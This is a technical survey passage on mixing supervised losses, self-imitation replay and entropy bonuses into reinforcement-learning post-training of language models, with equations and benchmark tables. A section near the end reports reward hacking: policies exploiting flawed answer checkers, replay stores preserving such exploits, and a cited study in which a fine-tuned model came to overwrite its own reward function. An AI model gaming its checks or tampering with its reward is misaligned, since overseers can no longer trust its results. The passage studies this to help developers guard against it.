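$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\hat{A}(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*) \sim D_{\text{demo}}}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\right]$$

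The reinforcement learning term can only reinforce responses that the policy samples, while the supervised term raises the probability of the demonstration however unlikely it is under the policy. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, make this difference explicit by rewriting the supervised term as a policy gradient. Its implicit reward is $1/\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ for an exact copy of the demonstration and zero for anything else. If the policy has a one-in-a-million chance of writing the demonstration, an exact copy gets a reward of a million, while an equally good answer with one word changed gets nothing.

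The supervised loss also cannot single out a bad response. At each position, it raises the logit of the demonstrated token (the raw score behind its probability) by $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability, and lowers the logit of every other token by that token's own probability. The logit of a token that begins a different correct solution therefore falls as much as that of an equally probable token that begins a wrong one. In reinforcement learning, the wrong solution would get a negative advantage and the correct one a positive advantage.

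GRPO's gradient becomes zero once all the answers in a group are correct, while the supervised gradient continues until the policy assigns the demonstration a probability of 1.

### ChatGLM and Kimi K2

In *ChatGLM-RLHF*, Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) describe how they aligned the Chinese chat model ChatGLM, in 6- and 32-billion-parameter versions. SFT had taught the model to call itself ChatGLM when asked who it was, but after RLHF it called itself "an AI assistant". It also began to produce invalid JSON. The team suspects that the RLHF data differed too much from the SFT data, or that the reward model could not judge such details. The second explanation is plausible, since even the larger reward model agreed with human preferences on only 65% of test pairs.

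"ChatGLM-RLHF" kept the KL penalty and added a next-token loss on a small number of human-annotated, task-specific prompts and responses. Its 32-billion-parameter PPO model beat the SFT model on 30% of human comparisons, lost on 15%, and tied on the rest. On AlignBench, a set of 683 Chinese questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, PPO raised the average score from 6.37 to 6.75 but lowered the professional knowledge score from 7.47 to 7.27.

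Hou and colleagues report that the supervised loss can reduce such shifts in ability, but their ablation removed a different component, a baseline score subtracted from the reward. They didn't publish a run without the supervised loss or count how often the model gave its own name correctly. The overall gain over SFT therefore can't be attributed to the supervised loss.

Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, uses a similar term. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) calls it a "PTX loss", after InstructGPT, but Moonshot computes it on hand-selected, high-quality samples. The choice of text matters because the term reinforces whatever the developers selected, while InstructGPT's version also brought back common misconceptions from the web.

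K2's reinforcement-learning objective limits how far the policy moves from the previous policy, but that previous policy changes throughout training. The PTX loss is the only part of the objective that ties the policy to fixed text. The developers say they added it to keep the model from forgetting valuable data and overfitting to the training tasks, and that it substantially improved generalization across domains. They don't report its weight, the dataset size or scores from a run without it.

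Neither model, then, provides an ablation of the supervised loss. The controlled comparisons come from smaller models trained on math problems.

### When all eight answers are wrong

In RLVR, a demonstration can teach the policy something about a problem it never solves. How strongly it affects the policy depends on how the policy's own attempts turned out, as a small example shows. Suppose the loss is

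$$L(\theta) = (1-\mu)\,L_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) + \mu\, L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

and the policy writes eight answers to a problem, each earning 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

If all eight responses are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the problem contributes only the supervised gradient. Lowering the supervised loss weight $\mu$ makes this gradient smaller but gives the reward no more influence. If this happened on every problem for many batches, Adam would rescale the gradient, and the policy would move about as far at $\mu = 0.02$ as at $\mu = 0.5$.

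If four of the eight answers are right, the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, so the weight $\mu$ now matters. Suppose each answer has 1,000 tokens, the expert's solution has 6,000, and each loss averages over its own tokens. At $\mu = 0.1$, the coefficient has magnitude $0.9/8{,}000$ for a sampled token and $0.1/6{,}000$ for an expert token, so a sampled token counts almost seven times as much. At $\mu = 0.5$, an expert token counts a third more than a sampled token.

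Even at $\mu = 0.1$, however, a low-probability expert token can have a larger effect than a sampled token, because the policy mostly samples high-probability tokens. Reinforcing a sampled token with a probability of 0.9 changes its logit in proportion to 0.1, while the factor for an expert token with a probability of 0.01 is 0.99. After multiplying by the coefficients, the expert token's logit changes about one and a half times as much as the sampled token's.

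Experiments with a fixed weight on the supervised loss have had mixed results. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 45,000 math problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Reinforcement learning alone averaged 45.5 on six math benchmarks. Adding a supervised loss on one expert solution for every seven sampled answers lowered the average to 40.1. Training with the added loss also took far more computing time than the paper's own method, because the policy had copied the expert's long answers, so it took longer to generate each batch.

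By contrast, *SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary test in which the plain sum of the two losses did better than reinforcement learning alone. The test used the same base model and collection of problems, so neither explains the disagreement.

### Putting the expert's solution in the group

Yan and colleagues' method, LUFFY, places one expert solution in a GRPO group with seven of the policy's own answers instead of adding a separate supervised loss. The expert solution's advantage therefore depends on how well the other seven did. In their runs, the advantage is the reward minus the group's average. If all seven answers are wrong, the expert's solution gets an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong answer gets −0.125, so the policy learns to avoid its failures as well as to imitate the expert. If all seven are right, every advantage is zero and the imitation stops.

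Because the policy didn't write the expert's solution, GRPO's probability ratio would have to divide the policy's probability for each token, $p$, by the expert's. Yan and colleagues set the expert's probability to 1, which avoids running the expert model and makes the ratio equal to $p$. The change in the token's logit is then proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero for a token that is very unlikely under the policy.

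As a result, the policy reinforced expert tokens it already favored and ignored unfamiliar ones. Its entropy collapsed faster than under ordinary reinforcement learning, and after a quick start, its accuracy ended up at about the same level. LUFFY therefore replaces $p$ with

$$f(p) = \frac{p}{p+\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 0.1$$

which gives the strongest push to tokens with a probability of about 8%. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which uses LUFFY as a baseline, tried 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 for $\gamma$ and also chose 0.1.

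LUFFY averaged 50.1 on the math benchmarks, compared with 48.2 for SFT followed by reinforcement learning. On three tests of science and general knowledge, it scored 57.8, about the same as reinforcement learning alone at 57.3. It also successfully trained Llama-3.1-8B on a set of harder problems where ordinary reinforcement learning failed because the reward fell to zero.

### Controlling each token's influence

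Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) kept the explicit supervised loss in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*. Their method, CHORD, uses the weighting in the eight-answer example above. Ordinary SFT followed by reinforcement learning is the special case in which $\mu$ starts at 1 and later drops to 0.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already had its own way of answering, on 5,000 demonstrations from DeepSeek-R1 and 20,000 other problems. Fixing the weight $\mu$ on the supervised loss at 0.1 or 0.5 hurt performance, and 0.02 brought no significant improvement over reinforcement learning alone. Lowering $\mu$ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps worked better, but the policy copied DeepSeek-R1 wholesale. Its math answers grew from an average of 659 tokens to 6,081, close to DeepSeek-R1's 6,132.

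The plain supervised loss also made the policy's entropy jump, as unfamiliar tokens disrupted its existing patterns. Weighting each token's loss by the token's probability $p$ made entropy collapse instead. A second version, CHORD-$\phi$, therefore multiplies the loss on each token by $\phi = p(1-p)$, which is small for tokens that are nearly certain or nearly impossible. It keeps $\mu$ at 0.1.

The table shows how strongly each rule raises the logit of an expert token, before multiplying by $\mu$ or the advantage.

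| Policy's probability for the token | Plain supervised loss | Weighted by $p$ | LUFFY | CHORD-$\phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In LUFFY, Yan and colleagues consider very unlikely tokens potential new skills, while in CHORD-$\phi$, Zhang and colleagues consider them a source of disruption. This difference may be partly due to the starting models, since LUFFY's main experiments used a base model with no established style as an assistant.

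| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 45.8 |
| Best SFT, then reinforcement learning | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 51.3 |
| CHORD with decreasing $\mu$ | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 43.3 |
| CHORD-$\phi$ | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 56.2 |

The version with the decreasing weight did well on the math competitions AMC and AIME but scored below plain reinforcement learning on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. This fits Chen and colleagues' conclusion that training on text from other sources is riskier for existing abilities than training on text the model writes itself. CHORD-$\phi$ avoided that drop, and its math answers averaged 2,444 tokens, so it copied much less of the expert's style.

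### Weights that follow entropy or success

SRFT adjusts the weight of the whole supervised loss according to the policy's entropy $H$:

$$w_{\text{SFT}} = 0.5\,e^{-H}, \qquad w_{\text{RL}} = 0.1\,e^{H}$$

The first weight multiplies the loss on demonstrations, and the second multiplies the reinforcement of the policy's own correct answers. Wrong answers keep a weight of 1. As $H$ rises from 0.1 to 1, the first weight falls from about 0.45 to 0.18 and the second rises from about 0.11 to 0.27. The policy imitates less when it is uncertain, which is when Fu and colleagues expect a mismatch with the expert to be most harmful. The second weight is meant to keep correct answers from making the policy deterministic too quickly. SRFT also puts the demonstrations in the GRPO group, as LUFFY does.

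SRFT averaged 59.1 on five math benchmarks in its ablation study. Fixing the supervised weight at 1 lowered this to 55.1, and fixing the other weight at 1 lowered it to 56.2. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that the weights should adapt to entropy. But $w_{\text{SFT}}$ can never exceed 0.5, so fixing it at 1 also at least doubled it. A constant weight of about 0.3 might have done as well as the adaptive one.

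Other methods choose between the two losses for each prompt. HPT uses SFT if all the policy's answers are wrong and GRPO otherwise, so it doesn't have to balance the two losses. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer variant called TRAPO, which instead splits each response, applying a supervised loss to the beginning of an expert solution and reinforcement learning to the policy's continuation.

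Methods that turn off imitation when the policy succeeds depend on a reliable checker. If a policy learns a trick that makes wrong answers pass, HPT stops using the demonstration, and the expert's advantage in LUFFY falls to zero once every answer passes. The Q-filter has the same weakness.

### Mixing compared with SFT first

All these methods appeared to outperform SFT followed by reinforcement learning, but *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech et al., 2026) found that software bugs had weakened many of the baselines.

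The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, training code often divides a batch into smaller pieces and adds up their gradients before updating the weights. In one memory-saving mode, only the first piece's gradient reached the optimizer. A second bug, in the framework OpenRLHF, averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged the results, which gave too much weight to tokens in pieces with little text. Fixing both raised an SFT model's average score on six benchmarks from 48.3 to 54.0, and the DeepSpeed fix accounted for most of the gain.

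The DeepSpeed bug did not affect the mixed methods themselves, which ran on different software. Early versions of that software did have the averaging bug, so Limozin and colleagues corrected it before rerunning LUFFY. SRFT's baseline had another problem, because its SFT stage used a learning rate a tenth as high as the others, twice the batch size and a different schedule. When Limozin and colleagues tried these settings, the average fell from 53.8 to 48.3.

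They then ran the sequence correctly on the problems and demonstrations that LUFFY, SRFT and HPT had used. For Qwen, the table gives the other methods' published scores.

| Method | Math, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Science and general knowledge, same model | Math, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then 500 steps of reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 | 14.4 |
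| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |

On math, the sequence scored clearly higher than the other methods, and even SFT alone beat LUFFY. On the other tests, only SRFT did better than the sequence. With just 50 steps of reinforcement learning at a higher learning rate, the sequence scored 55.6 on math and used $3.63 \times 10^{19}$ computing operations, compared with $6.65 \times 10^{19}$ for LUFFY.

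The Llama scores are less comparable. LUFFY's score comes from a new run with a long prompt that Yan and colleagues had found the base model couldn't follow, while the SRFT and HPT scores are published results with a simpler prompt. But SRFT and HPT also scored more than 20 points below the sequence, so the prompt is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Limozin and colleagues attribute the result to the order of learning. After SFT, Llama solved about 60% of the training problems at the start of reinforcement learning, so most groups contained some correct answers. With LUFFY, the solve rate never reached 30%, and the model had to learn the mathematics from demonstrations while most of its own attempts provided little signal.

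The learning rate may matter just as much. The SFT stage used a rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and, with the settings of Yan and colleagues, went through the demonstrations three times. LUFFY used the same demonstrations with a rate of $10^{-6}$, which is typical for reinforcement learning, and its 64,000 uses of demonstrations amount to about one and a half passes. A joint update has only one learning rate, and a rate high enough to learn quickly from demonstrations may be too high for stable reinforcement learning. Limozin and colleagues reran LUFFY with its original settings, so they didn't test whether this accounts for the gap.

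Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, offer further evidence that learning from demonstrations first helps. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles that it could solve by working either forward or backward. One set of demonstrations showed only forward reasoning, another only backward reasoning, and a third both. All three SFT models solved about 80% of short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer ones, the first two stalled at about 60% and 50%, while the third exceeded 95% because it learned which method suited each problem. The researchers saw no new strategies emerge during reinforcement learning. But they didn't test a joint loss, so mixing in demonstrations during reinforcement learning might also have supplied the missing strategy.

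CHORD is the main case where mixing may still have an advantage. Its baseline used the best SFT model from a search over learning rates and training lengths. It also had only 5,000 demonstrations, and the model it trained was already an assistant. Limozin and colleagues didn't rerun CHORD, though they list it among the methods whose SFT baselines may need checking. They also leave open whether a mixed stage could improve a model that has already had proper SFT.

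ChatGLM and Kimi K2 used the supervised loss after an SFT stage, mainly to retain what the model had learned. The math comparisons are therefore weak evidence about whether the loss was useful in these two models. The missing experiment is to run RLHF from the same SFT model with and without the loss, and compare how often each resulting model gives its correct name or writes valid JSON.

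## Supervised losses on the model's own successful answers

A developer without demonstrations can save the policy's own rewarded answers and later train on them again with an ordinary next-token loss.

### Self-imitation in games

Oh, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Imitation Learning*, tried this on Atari games. Their agent stored each step it took, together with the total reward $R$ that followed. The loss on a stored action $a$ in situation $s$ is

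$$L^{\text{sil}} = -\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\max\left(R - V_\theta(s),\, 0\right)$$

where $V_\theta(s)$ is the reward the agent now expects. If an old action led to a reward of 10 where the agent now expects 4, the agent imitates it with weight 6. Once it expects 10 or more, the weight is zero. Steps with a large gap also come up for training more often.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent needs a key to open a door. Without self-imitation, it picked up the key occasionally but never learned to get it reliably. With the added loss, it learned this quickly and so reached the door with the key often enough to learn to open it. Over 49 games, the median score relative to human players rose from 96.1% to 138.7%. The loss did not help in Venture, where the agent never earned a reward and so had nothing to imitate. In a few other games, such as James Bond, the agent improved quickly and then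 got stuck with a mediocre strategy. Using fewer imitation updates, or a smaller weight on the loss late in training, fixed this.

Oh and colleagues also tested the usual correction for data from an older policy, which multiplies each gradient by a probability ratio like PPO's. The median score fell to 46.8%, below that of the agent without replay. They suspect the ratio caused the drop, since it leaves almost no gradient for actions the agent has stopped taking. LUFFY's first version ignored unfamiliar expert tokens for much the same reason. A plain next-token loss has no such ratio, so it can bring back an answer the policy has stopped giving.

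### Extra weight for correct answers

*VAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance, uses a simpler version for math, without a store of old answers. Whenever the policy samples correct answers, it adds their average next-token loss to the PPO loss with a weight of $\mu = 0.1$.

The added loss has more effect than that weight suggests, because the PPO loss averages over all $N$ tokens in the batch, while the added loss averages only over the tokens in correct answers. If these are a fraction $f$ of the batch, each gets an extra coefficient of $\mu/(fN)$, which has the same effect on fresh samples as raising its advantage by $\mu/f$. With $\mu = 0.1$, the increase is 0.2 when half the tokens belong to correct answers and 5 when one in fifty does. The loss therefore adds the most weight to each correct token on hard problems, where ByteDance's developers wanted the model to learn more from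 each rare success.

Qwen2.5-32B scored 60 on the AIME 2024 competition problems with the full recipe and 54 without the added loss. Three runs of the full recipe all peaked at 60 to 61, so the difference is probably not chance.

However, VAPO can't recover a solution that the policy no longer samples. Recovering one requires stored answers, which few developers keep. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for language models as almost entirely on-policy. One exception it lists is RLEP, which mixes correct answers from an earlier run into every update.

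### Measuring what a policy forgets

*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) contains the most thorough test of replaying past successes. It studies forgetting within the trained task rather than the loss of pretrained abilities outside it.

A policy can forget how to solve some problems even if the set of prompts never changes, because it learns from answers it samples itself. In GRPO, a problem provides no learning signal when its sampled answers are all right or all wrong, but updates on other problems can still make the policy worse at it. If the policy becomes so unlikely to solve the problem that no sampled answer is right, reinforcement learning has no correct answers to reinforce and can't restore the lost ability.

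Average accuracy hides this, so Shen and colleagues follow each problem separately. Let $m(q,t)$ be the share of correct answers to problem $q$ at checkpoint $t$, and $m^*(q,t)$ the highest share up to that point. They define

$$\text{attained gain} = \mathbb{E}_q\left[m^*(q,t) - m(q,0)\right], \qquad \text{unrecovered loss} = \mathbb{E}_q\left[m^*(q,t) - m(q,t)\right]$$

Subtracting the unrecovered loss from the attained gain cancels $m^*$ and leaves the net improvement, $\mathbb{E}_q[m(q,t) - m(q,0)]$. If the policy solves a problem 20% of the time at first, 80% at its best and 50% at the end, the attained gain is 60 points, the unrecovered loss is 30 and the net improvement is 30.

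The highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high, which can make a steadily improving policy appear to be forgetting. To correct for this, Shen and colleagues picked the best checkpoint using half the sampled answers and measured its accuracy on the other half. The corrected drop in accuracy still grew on math training problems under standard reinforcement learning, but it stayed small on coding training problems.

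### The same answers in a different order

To find out whether the order of the training data causes forgetting, they ran GRPO and saved every answer with a positive advantage. They then trained the starting model by SFT on these answers, once in their original order and once shuffled. They did this for six combinations of models (1.7 to 3 billion parameters) and tasks. The tasks were competition math, short Python programs and "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which the solver works out who is lying.

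In all six cases, the original order produced a higher attained gain but also more unrecovered loss. For Llama 3.2 3B on coding, shuffling reduced the unrecovered loss from 12.4 points to 4.3 and raised final accuracy from 53.2% to 57.0%. Shuffling improved final accuracy in four of the six cases. The puzzles were one exception, where it lowered final accuracy from 51.0% to 47.9%.

Since the answers were identical, their order must have made the difference. But shuffling also separates answers to the same problem that GRPO had generated together, so some of the benefit may come from more varied batches. Chen and colleagues found that SFT on a fixed set of answers causes more forgetting than GRPO, so the size of the effect may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

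A developer can't shuffle answers that the policy hasn't written yet, but can mix in old ones. In the ordered SFT runs, mixing in old answers reduced the unrecovered loss in all six cases, by 0.8 to 6.9 points.

### Replay during reinforcement learning

For the main experiments, Shen and colleagues used GRPO without a KL penalty and added the average log-probability of stored correct answers:

$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(q,y^+)\sim\nu}\left[\frac{1}{|y^+|}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid q, y^+_{<t})\right], \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

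Here $y^+$ is a stored answer and $\nu$ the rule for choosing one. The rule picks a problem with probability proportional to

$$(1-\tilde{p}(q))\; c(q)$$

where $\tilde{p}(q)$ is the share of correct answers the last time the policy attempted the problem. It then picks one of that problem's stored answers at random. A problem that the policy last solved in 2 of 16 attempts is 14 times as likely to come up as one it solved in 15 of 16. The cooldown factor $c(q)$ drops to 0 when a problem has just been replayed and climbs back to 1 over one pass through the training prompts. Without it, the same few problems could come up again and again on the strength of an outdated $\tilde{p}$.

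The rule gives zero priority to a problem that the policy solved in every attempt. If the policy later loses the ability to solve it, replay can't begin until the problem comes up again in normal training.

Each table cell shows the result of standard training, then the result with replay. Pass@1 is the average share of correct answers. Pass@64 is the share of problems solved by at least one of 64 sampled answers, which indicates how many problems the model can still solve at all.

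| Task and model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and knaves, Qwen2.5-3B | 93.4 → 96.6 | 98.0 → 100.0 | 92.6 → 92.6 | 5.7 → 2.4 |
| Cryptarithm, Qwen2.5-3B | 31.8 → 58.6 | 31.8 → 59.4 | 31.5 → 59.9 | 0.2 → 1.7 |
| Math, Qwen2.5-3B | 23.1 → 25.5 | 54.0 → 62.7 | 17.2 → 13.4 | 9.6 → 3.4 |
| Math, Llama 3.2 3B | 19.7 → 19.9 | 42.7 → 57.8 | 15.1 → 9.3 | 7.7 → 1.7 |
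| Math, Qwen3-8B | 34.4 → 41.3 | 68.8 → 75.5 | 28.2 → 22.1 | 17.5 → 4.5 |
| Coding, Qwen3-1.7B | 63.0 → 65.2 | 70.3 → 83.7 | 38.7 → 37.1 | 7.9 → 4.1 |
| Coding, Qwen2.5-3B | 66.7 → 67.0 | 80.0 → 83.5 | 30.6 → 27.9 | 6.3 → 3.2 |
| Coding, Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5 → 59.6 | 69.8 → 77.9 | 45.8 → 42.4 | 9.1 → 6.6 |

On math and coding, replay always reduced the attained gain, but it usually helped overall because it reduced the unrecovered loss by more. On math, Qwen3-8B gained 6.1 points less but lost 13.0 points less, so it finished 6.9 points higher. For Llama on coding, replay reduced the gain slightly more than the loss, which lowered pass@1 by 0.9 points, but pass@64 rose by 8.1.

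On these two tasks, replay mostly preserves the model's original pass@64 rather than raising it. Qwen3-8B's pass@64 on math was 77.3 before reinforcement learning, 68.8 after standard training, and 75.5 after training with replay.

Results differed on cryptarithm puzzles, in which letters stand for the digits of an addition. The starting model succeeded on only 0.4% of attempts, and standard training stopped improving it within 150 steps. The trained model's final pass@1 and pass@64 were both 31.8, so it solved each test puzzle either almost every time or never. Groups containing both correct and incorrect answers had almost disappeared from standard training, but more of these groups continued to appear with replay.

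Shen and colleagues blame the standstill on forgetting. An unrecovered loss of only 0.2 points is consistent with this, because rare solutions barely affect the measure. If the policy used to solve a puzzle once in 64 attempts and now never does, the loss on that puzzle is only 1.6 points, even though those rare successes were the policy's only source of reward on it.

In another coding test, Shen and colleagues kept past rewards but not the answers, replacing GRPO's group average with the average of a problem's last 64 or 128 rewards. A group of wrong answers then still produces a gradient if the policy solved the problem earlier in that window, but this gradient only discourages the wrong answers and doesn't supply a right one. The change improved pass@1 over standard training but left more unrecovered loss and a lower pass@64 than replay.

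### Replay compared with a KL penalty

A KL penalty also limits forgetting, but it keeps the policy close to a reference model that had not yet learned the solutions added later in training. Shen and colleagues compared replay with a KL penalty on math at learning rates from $6 \times 10^{-7}$ to $6 \times 10^{-6}$. Standard training collapsed at $3 \times 10^{-6}$ and above, and a KL penalty did not reliably prevent this. With replay, training remained stable and accuracy kept rising. Replay at $6 \times 10^{-6}$ had a higher attained gain and a lower unrecovered loss than the KL penalty at $3 \times 10^{-6}$.

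Some of this stability could come from slower learning from the reward, as with InstructGPT's pretraining text. Slower learning can't explain all of it, because standard training at lower learning rates did not match replay's best result.

The KL penalty did better on coding. The starting model could already solve most of the coding problems within 64 attempts, so staying close to it preserved most of its pass@64. However, the stronger of the two penalties sharply reduced the gain achieved.

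### When replay narrows the policy

Replay can also make a policy's outputs less varied. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025), from Tencent, reports that plain self-imitation harmed a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that was learning to use a code interpreter. The model overfitted to the few successes it had stored, its entropy collapsed, and it stopped exploring before it had learned to use the tool well.

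To address this, Tencent starts with a small replay weight and increases it during training, whereas DAPG decreases its weight. Increasing the weight makes sense because a policy's own successes, unlike human demonstrations, improve as the policy does. Tencent also discards stored answers whose rewards no longer exceed the typical recent reward. With these changes, replay raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate on simulated household tasks from 72.8% to 88.9%.

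A small store of successes isn't always harmful, though. Replay helped most on Cryptarithm, where correct answers were also scarce. Shen and colleagues' cooldown may have prevented overfitting, but they don't report a run without it.

### When the checker can be fooled

Shen and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters and assumed the checker was correct, so they didn't study what happens when wrong answers pass and enter the store. There seems to be no published test of their kind of replay with a checker known to be faulty. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses a flawed checker to train a 4-billion-parameter policy and an exact one to score every answer, a design that would suit such a test if a replay term were added. The discussion below therefore relies on reasoning rather than experimental results.

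The replay store contains only the attempts in which an exploit worked, so the replay loss treats an unreliable trick like a dependable solution. In GRPO, the failed attempts count against such a trick. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, one policy's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the checker had a consistent error triggered by the word "python", but a policy did not exploit an error that occurred only half the time.

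Failures on other problems can also suppress an exploit. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model to multiply single digits, using a checker that accepted one wrong answer per problem as well as the right one. At the start, about 13% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. Under GRPO, this share fell by about 10 percentage points when the accepted wrong answer differed between problems, and rose by 66 points when it was the same for all of them. If most problems reject a wrong answer, their negative advantages make it less likely on every problem, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. The replay loss has no negative advantages, so it would work against this correction.

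The priority rule adds to the danger. Suppose the policy can't solve a problem but passes the checker with an exploit once in 100 attempts. With 16 attempts per visit, each visit has a 15% chance of adding an exploit to the store. That exploit is then the only stored answer to the problem, and the problem has nearly the highest possible priority.

If the policy first solved a problem honestly, replay might help it keep doing so, because training on the stored honest answers keeps them probable after the policy discovers a shortcut.

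Some related evidence suggests that training can spread the flaws in successful answers. In *ExGRPO*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2025) replayed math answers whose final result was correct, including some with faulty reasoning. They describe a "snowball effect" in which repeated training on lucky answers leads to systematic errors, and they traced one habit, inserting invalid code into math solutions, to such answers. Their method replays answers through a weighted policy gradient, so it doesn't directly test the next-token loss. They now replay the stored answer the policy is least uncertain about, which may filter out lucky guesses but would easily let through an exploit the policy already uses often.

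*Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) used supervised training alone, fine-tuning GPT-4o mini on its own successful answers to a series of tasks that it could game. When the model produced these answers over several attempts within one conversation, the training sometimes led it to overwrite its own reward function on a later task. This never happened when the model produced its answers in single attempts.

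Developers who find an exploit during training usually repair the checker or cancel the reward. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), for example, describes a grader that sets the reward for confirmed exploits to zero before the advantages are computed. Developers who use replay would also have to recheck the stored answers. Otherwise, the policy's success rate on the affected problems could drop after the repair, and the priority rule would then choose the stored exploits for those problems more often.

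## Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus is meant to keep the policy from settling on the first approach that works. It is intended to help earlier than replaying past successes, which can keep a solution available only after the policy has found it once. The KL penalty contains an entropy bonus, so developers who drop the penalty have to add a bonus separately if they still want the effect.

### The bonus and its gradient

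The entropy at position $t$ is $H_t = -\sum_a p_a \log p_a$, where $p_a$ is the policy's probability for token $a$. With the natural logarithm, its unit is the nat. Two tokens with 90% and 10% give 0.33 nats, and two with 50% each give 0.69. Developers usually add the average of $H_t$ over the sampled text to the objective, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. The gradient with respect to a token's logit $z_a$ is

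$$\frac{\partial H_t}{\partial z_a} = p_a\left(-\log p_a - H_t\right)$$

Here $-\log p_a$ measures how surprising the token is. The bonus raises the logits of tokens that are more surprising than average and lowers the others. In the 90/10 example, it pushes the second token's logit up by 0.2 and the first's down by 0.2, regardless of which token is right.

The factor $p_a$ makes the bonus weak for unlikely tokens. A token with a one-in-a-million chance gets a push of only about 0.00001, so the bonus has to take effect before the policy has almost stopped producing a solution, because it can't bring the solution back afterward.

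This gradient treats the text so far as given. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, derives the gradient for the entropy of a whole response of length $T$:

$$\nabla_\theta H = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_h \mid x, y_{<h}) \sum_{t=h}^{T} -\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

When an entropy term is part of the reward, the coefficient of each token is the total surprise of that token and everything after it, so the policy also learns to prefer tokens that lead to unpredictable text. Entropy terms are usually placed in the loss instead, where they only change how spread out the policy is at the positions it visited.

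### How reward training uses up entropy

Without a bonus, entropy usually falls during reinforcement learning, often to near zero. When a sampled token has a positive advantage, its logit rises and the logits of all other tokens fall. The policy mostly samples tokens that already have high probability, so it reinforces those most often. Negative advantages have the opposite effect, moving probability away from these tokens.

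Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested separately how tokens with positive and negative advantages affect entropy in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Ordinary GRPO with four updates per batch ended with an entropy of 0.018. Entropy ended at 0.015 when they left out the tokens with negative advantages, and at 0.88 when they left out those with positive advantages.

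The learning signal shrinks along with the entropy. As the policy's answers to a problem become more alike, so do their rewards, and GRPO's advantages approach zero. For a simplified policy with a separate logit for every token in every situation, Shen proves that the gradient of the expected reward is at most twice the response's entropy. The signal can therefore vanish while the policy still performs badly, since a policy that always writes the same wrong answer has zero entropy and zero gradient.

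As Shen reports, Cui, Zhang and colleagues found in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) that entropy dropped quickly while accuracy rose, and that accuracy stopped improving once entropy had collapsed. This suggests that training trades entropy for reward and stops when none is left. They also derived how much entropy changes in one step of an idealized policy-gradient method with learning rate $\eta$:

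$$H^{k+1} - H^{k} \approx -\eta\, \text{Cov}\left(\log \pi_\theta^k(y_t),\ \hat{A}_t\right)$$

Entropy falls when the tokens the policy already favors also have the highest advantages.

Jin and colleagues give reasons to doubt both halves of this account. The covariance they measured during training only weakly tracked the actual changes in entropy, perhaps because the derivation assumes plain gradient descent rather than Adam. When they used an adjustable bonus to hold entropy near its starting level, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems kept rising and ended at 34.0%, compared with 31.4% when entropy collapsed. Higher accuracy evidently doesn't require losing entropy, even if the two often go together.

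Entropy collapse may be milder in classic RLHF. In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO and tracked the average probability of the model's most likely token. It rose to about 0.99 on tasks with right-or-wrong rewards but only to about 0.88 with a learned reward model. They attribute the difference to the type of reward, but the prompts also differed, and open-ended requests may have contributed because they have many good answers.

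### From ten actions to 150,000 tokens

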